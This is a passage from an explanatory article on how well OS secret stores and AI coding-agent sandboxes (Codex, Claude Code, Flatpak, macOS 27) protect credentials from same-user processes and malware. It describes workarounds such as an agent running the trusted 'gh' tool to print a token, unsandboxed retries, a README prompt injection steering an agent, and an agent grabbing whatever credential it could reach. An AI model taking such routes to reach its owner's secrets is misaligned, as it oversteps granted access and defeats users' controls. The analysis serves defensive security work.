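An access prompt is worth the interruption only if a program can't easily get the secret some other way. Chen, GNOME's developers and Anthropic all doubt that a store can keep secrets from a program running under the store owner's account. Eric Lawrence, who has worked on Internet Explorer, Edge and Defender at Microsoft, gives a general version of their argument in *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself*, a 2023 post on the blog text/plain.

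### The sceptical argument

Applied to a secret store, the argument has five steps.

1. A program that uses a secret needs it in readable form at some point. A deployment tool can't send its token to the hosting company without having the token.
2. To protect the token from the user's other programs, the store has to trust the deployment tool and refuse the rest.
3. A same-user process can often start the trusted tool and have it do the work. It may also be able to imitate the tool, alter it or read its memory.
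4. If that fails, the process can wait until the tool has fetched the token, then look for it in the tool's output or in a cached copy.
5. The check therefore costs an attacker some effort, but it doesn't keep the secret.

Lawrence writes that a design is "doomed" if it relies on a program to protect a secret from an attacker on the same computer. A password manager, for instance, has to put the password into a web page, where a person or program with access to the page can read it. Lawrence borrows the point from a children's story in which Frog and Toad put their cookies in a box to stop themselves eating them, then realise they can open the box.

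How much of this holds depends on the system, mostly because of the third step.

| Can a same-user process... | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a trusted program fetch the secret? | Yes, if the program takes commands, as `security` and `gh` do | It has no need to, because Credential Manager answers any program | It has no need to with an unlocked GNOME keyring |
| pass as the trusted program? | Not if that program is a signed application with its own identity, but scripts in one interpreter share an identity | Chrome's decryption service checks for this, and Credential Manager doesn't | Yes with KWallet's older interface, and less easily with KeePassXC |
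| alter the program or read its memory? | An altered copy no longer matches the signature on the trusted list | Malware has inserted code into Chrome | Usually, although Fedora 45 limits it |

The third step of the argument is hardly necessary for Credential Manager and an unlocked GNOME keyring. On Linux, the rest of the desktop is just as open to a program its owner runs. Debarshi Ray added in Pardo's bug report that any process could hold its owner to ransom by threatening to delete the home folder. Stopping such a process from reading the keyring would not prevent this kind of harm.

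The argument fits signed Mac applications less well. Silverfort found that macOS prompts the user when another program requests Claude Desktop's key. An attacker could look for a flaw in Claude Desktop or wait for it to expose a token, but starting the application wouldn't make it print its key.

### Raising the cost of a read

Lawrence considers it as big a mistake to assume that every attacker is motivated enough to defeat a protection as to believe that the protection is invulnerable. A measure that makes theft much harder at a reasonable cost can be worth having even though someone will eventually get around it.

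Some of Lawrence's suggestions reduce what malware can steal. A company can keep an API key on its own server, which adds the key to each request from the user's program. Malware could still send requests through that server, but the server can limit their number and type. A short-lived token stolen from a cache soon expires. A key in a security chip is very hard to copy to another computer, though malware on the original computer can still use it through the chip.

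Lawrence also suggests involving the user when the computer may be compromised but its owner is honest. A program can encrypt the data again with a password that only the owner knows, or ask for confirmation on another device. This limits malware's opportunity to get the secret, because the secret isn't always available. A presence check limits malware in the same way.

An agent also differs from an attacker in its goal. The third and fourth steps assume a process that targets one particular secret and keeps trying to get it. Polencic's agent used whatever credential it could reach, but in Polencic's account it didn't alter a trusted program or forge a dialog. An access prompt can be enough to end such an agent's attempt, or at least to make it look for a credential that is easier to get.

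A capable coding agent could write the code for most of these workarounds, so it differs from a determined attacker in aim rather than ability. If a hidden instruction in a README describes the workaround, the agent may carry out a determined attacker's plan without having one of its own. One workaround needs no ill intent, because running `gh` is the natural way to do something on GitHub. An agent taking the shortest route will therefore go through the trusted program and never encounter the check.

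### Mac malware has to involve the user

Criminals who write credential-stealing malware have good reason to avoid access prompts, so their methods are some evidence of how much the prompts hinder them.

The security company Group-IB analysed a Mac stealer it named ClickLock, which someone had uploaded to a malware-scanning service in June 2026. The victim pastes a command into the terminal, probably because a web page presents this as a check that they are human. ClickLock exploits no flaw in macOS and needs no administrator rights. It shows a fake system dialog to get the login password. A separate part requests the key that protects Chrome's saved passwords, which triggers a genuine Keychain prompt. It then repeatedly closes the user's other programs until the user approves the request, and can keep doing so for about 34 days.

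Other Mac stealers also ask for the password. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* reports that Atomic Stealer, one of the best known, checks the password on the Mac itself before saving it. Objective-See found that it keeps showing the dialog until the user enters the right password, and CyberInsider reports that PamStealer does too. CrashStealer pretends that the password is needed to view a crash report. SecureMac's *CrashStealer Malware Uses Fake Mac Crash Reports to Steal Passwords* cites a finding by the security company Jamf that the malware then tries to unlock the login keychain with the password.

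Malware on Windows doesn't need the login password to read data that only DPAPI protects. Lawrence describes how malware in the user's account can read a browser's encrypted storage because it can use the user's encryption key. Chrome added app-bound encryption in response, and attackers have looked for technical ways around it. The Mac evidence is better, because it comes from malware samples that researchers analyzed, whereas the Windows evidence here is mainly an account of how the system works.

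The comparison suggests that a prompt turns a silent theft into one that needs the victim's help. Some victims will refuse or notice that something is wrong, but many won't. Group-IB counted at least 100 ClickLock victims in 33 countries after about two months, but none of these reports measures how many people refused a prompt.

A fake password dialog is also limited evidence about access prompts. The login password has other uses for a thief, including administrator tasks, so a stealer might ask for it even if the Keychain never showed an access prompt. ClickLock's treatment of the Chrome key is better evidence, because the malware devotes much effort to the access prompt itself.

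The fake dialogs probably work because the real ones look similar and explain little. A developer who types the keychain password a dozen times a day for an agent gets into the habit of entering it when prompted, which these stealers rely on.

### Giving the agent an identity of its own

The sceptical argument applies to programs that share an account and its privileges. Several arrangements avoid this situation by running the agent under a different account or blocking its access to the store. macOS 27 adds one that keeps the agent in the same account but denies it access to certain folders.

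| Arrangement | What the agent gets when it looks for the owner's secret |
|---|---|
| A second account | An empty store, or an error if the account's own store is locked |
| Codex's sandbox account on Windows | An empty set of credentials |
| A sandbox that blocks the store's service | An error |
| A filtered session bus | A store that seems to be absent |
| The Flatpak secret portal | A key that belongs to the agent's own application |
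| macOS 27's protected folders | A refusal, which the owner can lift in the settings |

None of these normally makes the store show an access prompt. The owner decides in advance what the agent may have, usually by putting a credential where the agent can reach it.

### A second account

On a Mac, each user's login keychain is in that user's home folder, according to Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs*. An agent that runs under a second account therefore has its own login keychain, which starts empty. If the agent runs `gh`, the tool finds no token and reports that nobody has logged in. The owner can then log in with a token that covers one repository.

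If nobody has logged in to the second account at the screen, its keychain may be locked, and reads then fail as they do over SSH. oldeucryptoboi describes the same error for background jobs. The second account also protects the owner only from what the agent runs itself. The agent needs access to the project's files, and if it edits a build script in a shared folder and the owner later runs that script, the script runs under the owner's account and can make requests to the owner's store.

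Full Disk Access, the macOS permission for programs such as backup tools, could weaken the separation between user accounts. *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that an app with this permission can reach "data from other user accounts". *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) describes macOS privacy protection as separate from ordinary file permissions, so even with this permission, an agent in a standard account should be unable to open another user's private files. Apple's warning may refer to programs with administrator rights. An agent's account has little need for Full Disk Access in any case. A copied login keychain would also be much harder to open on macOS 26.4 or later.

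On Windows, Codex runs sandboxed commands as a separate user, which keeps them from reading the developer's credentials in Credential Manager. They should also be unable to decrypt the developer's DPAPI-protected data, because DPAPI would use the sandbox user's keys. They can still read a token in a plain file if the sandbox user has permission to read that file. The harness itself runs as the developer and can read the developer's credentials.

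### What the agents' sandboxes let through

A sandbox can instead keep the agent under its owner's account and block the channel to the store. On macOS, programs find system services by name, and the sandbox's rules can list the names that a command may look up. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that Codex's rules start by denying everything, then allow commands to read any file. Services need their own entries. For example, a Python script couldn't look up the current user until OpenAI allowed the service that provides this information, in a code change titled *allow mach-lookup for com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo*.

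A command in Codex's sandbox should get an error when it requests a Keychain item, unless OpenAI has also allowed the Keychain's service. User reports seem consistent with this. According to Aident AI's *Codex Says Your GitHub CLI Token Is Invalid?*, `gh` commands that depend on the Keychain fail inside the sandbox and succeed outside it. Users see an error that the token is invalid, so they might replace a token that works.

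But that message doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked the Keychain. `gh` checks a token by contacting GitHub, and Codex's rules also deny network access by default. In *Ask mode cannot use valid gh auth, but Agent mode can*, a thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a reply to a similar complaint calls the message "a red herring". In that case, `gh` had read its token, and the sandbox had blocked only the connection to GitHub. So a Keychain read can succeed silently inside a sandbox even when the error suggests that it failed.

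Some sandboxes may deliberately allow access to the Keychain. *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions*, a proposed change for the code editor Zed, lists the Keychain's service among those that commands may use. A comment groups it with certificate checks for secure websites, which could explain why a developer would allow it. If a sandbox permits the service, the Keychain's ordinary rules apply, and items that trust the `security` tool are as exposed as before.

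**Claude Code's** sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own file tools follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers and the script that supplies an API key run with the user's full access. Anthropic's guide to the sandbox doesn't mention the Keychain. It warns that `gh` may fail to verify secure connections inside the sandbox on macOS, and suggests a setting that runs it outside the sandbox. `gh` then has the user's full access and its stored login, so an agent could use it to print the token.

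On Linux, the session bus normally uses a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. If the user has installed an optional filter, Claude Code's sandbox blocks these sockets, and a command that tries to connect gets an error. Otherwise, a sandboxed command can presumably still connect to the bus and read an unlocked GNOME keyring, even though it has no direct route to the internet. Blocking sockets can also cut off the SSH agent, the program that holds unlocked SSH keys. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, part of an open-source project's guide to running agents, lists this among the common symptoms.

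The filter matters even more on Windows. Claude Code can't sandbox commands there directly, so Anthropic recommends running it in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. WSL2 also lets Linux commands start Windows programs by passing requests through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command could start PowerShell on the Windows side, where all the developer's credentials are available without a prompt.

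A command refused inside the sandbox may still run outside it, because Claude can ask to retry a failed command without the sandbox. In manual mode the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode a classifier model approves or rejects the retry. If the user has turned permission checks off, or has already approved that kind of command, the retry runs without a prompt. A strict setting disables these retries, but commands the user has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

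Codex users can make similar exceptions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, which keeps Codex's logins in the system's secret store and lets common commands that OpenAI considers benign run outside the sandbox without approval. The store's protection depends on whether any of these commands can be made to fetch a secret.

Claude Code also has a setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token. The owner lists the environment variable that holds the token. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved website, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the token. The command can log in, but the only credential it could copy is the placeholder. This is close to Lawrence's suggestion of adding the key on a server. The setting doesn't prevent misuse of the account, since the proxy adds the token to harmful requests as well as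 useful ones.

The setting also works for credential files on Linux and in WSL2, but on a Mac it blocks them completely. It doesn't cover items in a secret store. The proxy has to decrypt the command's web traffic to find the placeholder, and Anthropic still describes the option that allows this as experimental.

Hiding a credential from an agent can lead it to act as if the user had never logged in. In Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, an agent that tries to open a hidden credential file on Linux gets "No such file or directory", with no sign that access was denied. It might then start a new login or search for another token.

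Isolating the whole harness leaves fewer gaps. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments describes running all of Claude Code in a container, which also isolates its file tools and MCP servers. A container can't access the host's session bus unless someone shares it, so the agent finds either no store or an empty one. The agent also can't reach its own saved login, so the user has to provide another.

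### Filtering the session bus

Ray and Schirone both named Flatpak as a way to separate one user's applications from each other on Linux. Ray wanted portals to act as user-controlled gateways to files, hardware and secrets. A Flatpak application can't impersonate another program on D-Bus, because it starts inside the sandbox and can reach the bus only through a filter.

If the filter hides the Secret Service, a sandboxed application can't find it, much as if no keyring were installed, and no dialog appears. The application can instead use the secret portal, which gives it a key for encrypting its own data. The portal offers no way to request another application's password, so the user is never asked to approve such a request.

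A packager can, however, give a Flatpak application direct access to the Secret Service, and some older applications need this. Such an application can read everything in an unlocked GNOME keyring, like any program outside the sandbox. An agent packaged as a Flatpak may therefore be able to read the keyring, and its owner has to check its permissions to find out.

### Protected folders in macOS 27

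Apple has begun to restrict which folders a program on the Mac can open. A browser keeps its cookies and saved passwords in files outside the Keychain, which holds only the key that decrypts them. Until recently, any program the user ran could copy most of those files.

In August 2026, an update to XProtect, the malware protection in macOS, added a list of eight applications: four browsers (Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox), three cryptocurrency wallets and the chat program Discord. For each application, the list gives a data folder and the code-signing identities of the programs that may open it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026). The article connects the list to Apple's release notes for macOS 27, according to which access may be "denied by default", with an override in the Privacy & Security settings.

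A developer whom Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* had noticed the effect by accident. Terminal could no longer open Firefox's folder, but it could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple chose the protected applications by hand and included no coding agents, so Codex's `auth.json` and the settings files that hold MCP tokens are as readable as before.

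A second change in macOS 27 covers many more applications. macOS keeps each sandboxed app's data in a folder called a container, and apps from the same developer can share another kind of container. Earlier versions showed a dialog when a different developer's program tried to open one of these folders. Crosley explains in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* that macOS 27 refuses without a prompt, and that the failure can look like a missing file. The data protection keychain also refuses silently. Without a prompt, an agent can't wear its owner down with repeated requests, but the owner may not find out that it tried to open the folder.

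macOS may show the owner a message for the eight listed applications. A help page from BrowserFairy, a utility that needs to read browser profiles, suggests this by telling users where to go if they have "already dismissed it". Users then turn on access for each browser separately. One of Tsai's readers wanted to edit Firefox's files from a terminal, as Firefox's developers intended, and complained that there had to be a way to opt out.

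For these folder permissions, macOS treats a command-line tool as part of the application that launched it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). The Keychain, however, checks only the tool itself. If the owner lets Terminal open Chrome's folder, every command an agent runs in Terminal can open it too. The agent would still need Chrome's key from the Keychain, and using the `security` tool to get it should trigger a prompt. ClickLock shows that both obstacles can fail in the same way, because it also walks its victims through giving Terminal Full Disk Access.

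Apple is making that permission harder to give. In the test version of macOS 27.3, the main button offers access to chosen folders instead. To give full access, the user has to confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password, according to Tsai (2026) in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. The third test version also shows how many emails or messages the app could read, according to Levytam (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*. These warnings apply only to new requests, so a terminal that already has Full Disk Access will keep it after the update, as will the agents that run inside it.
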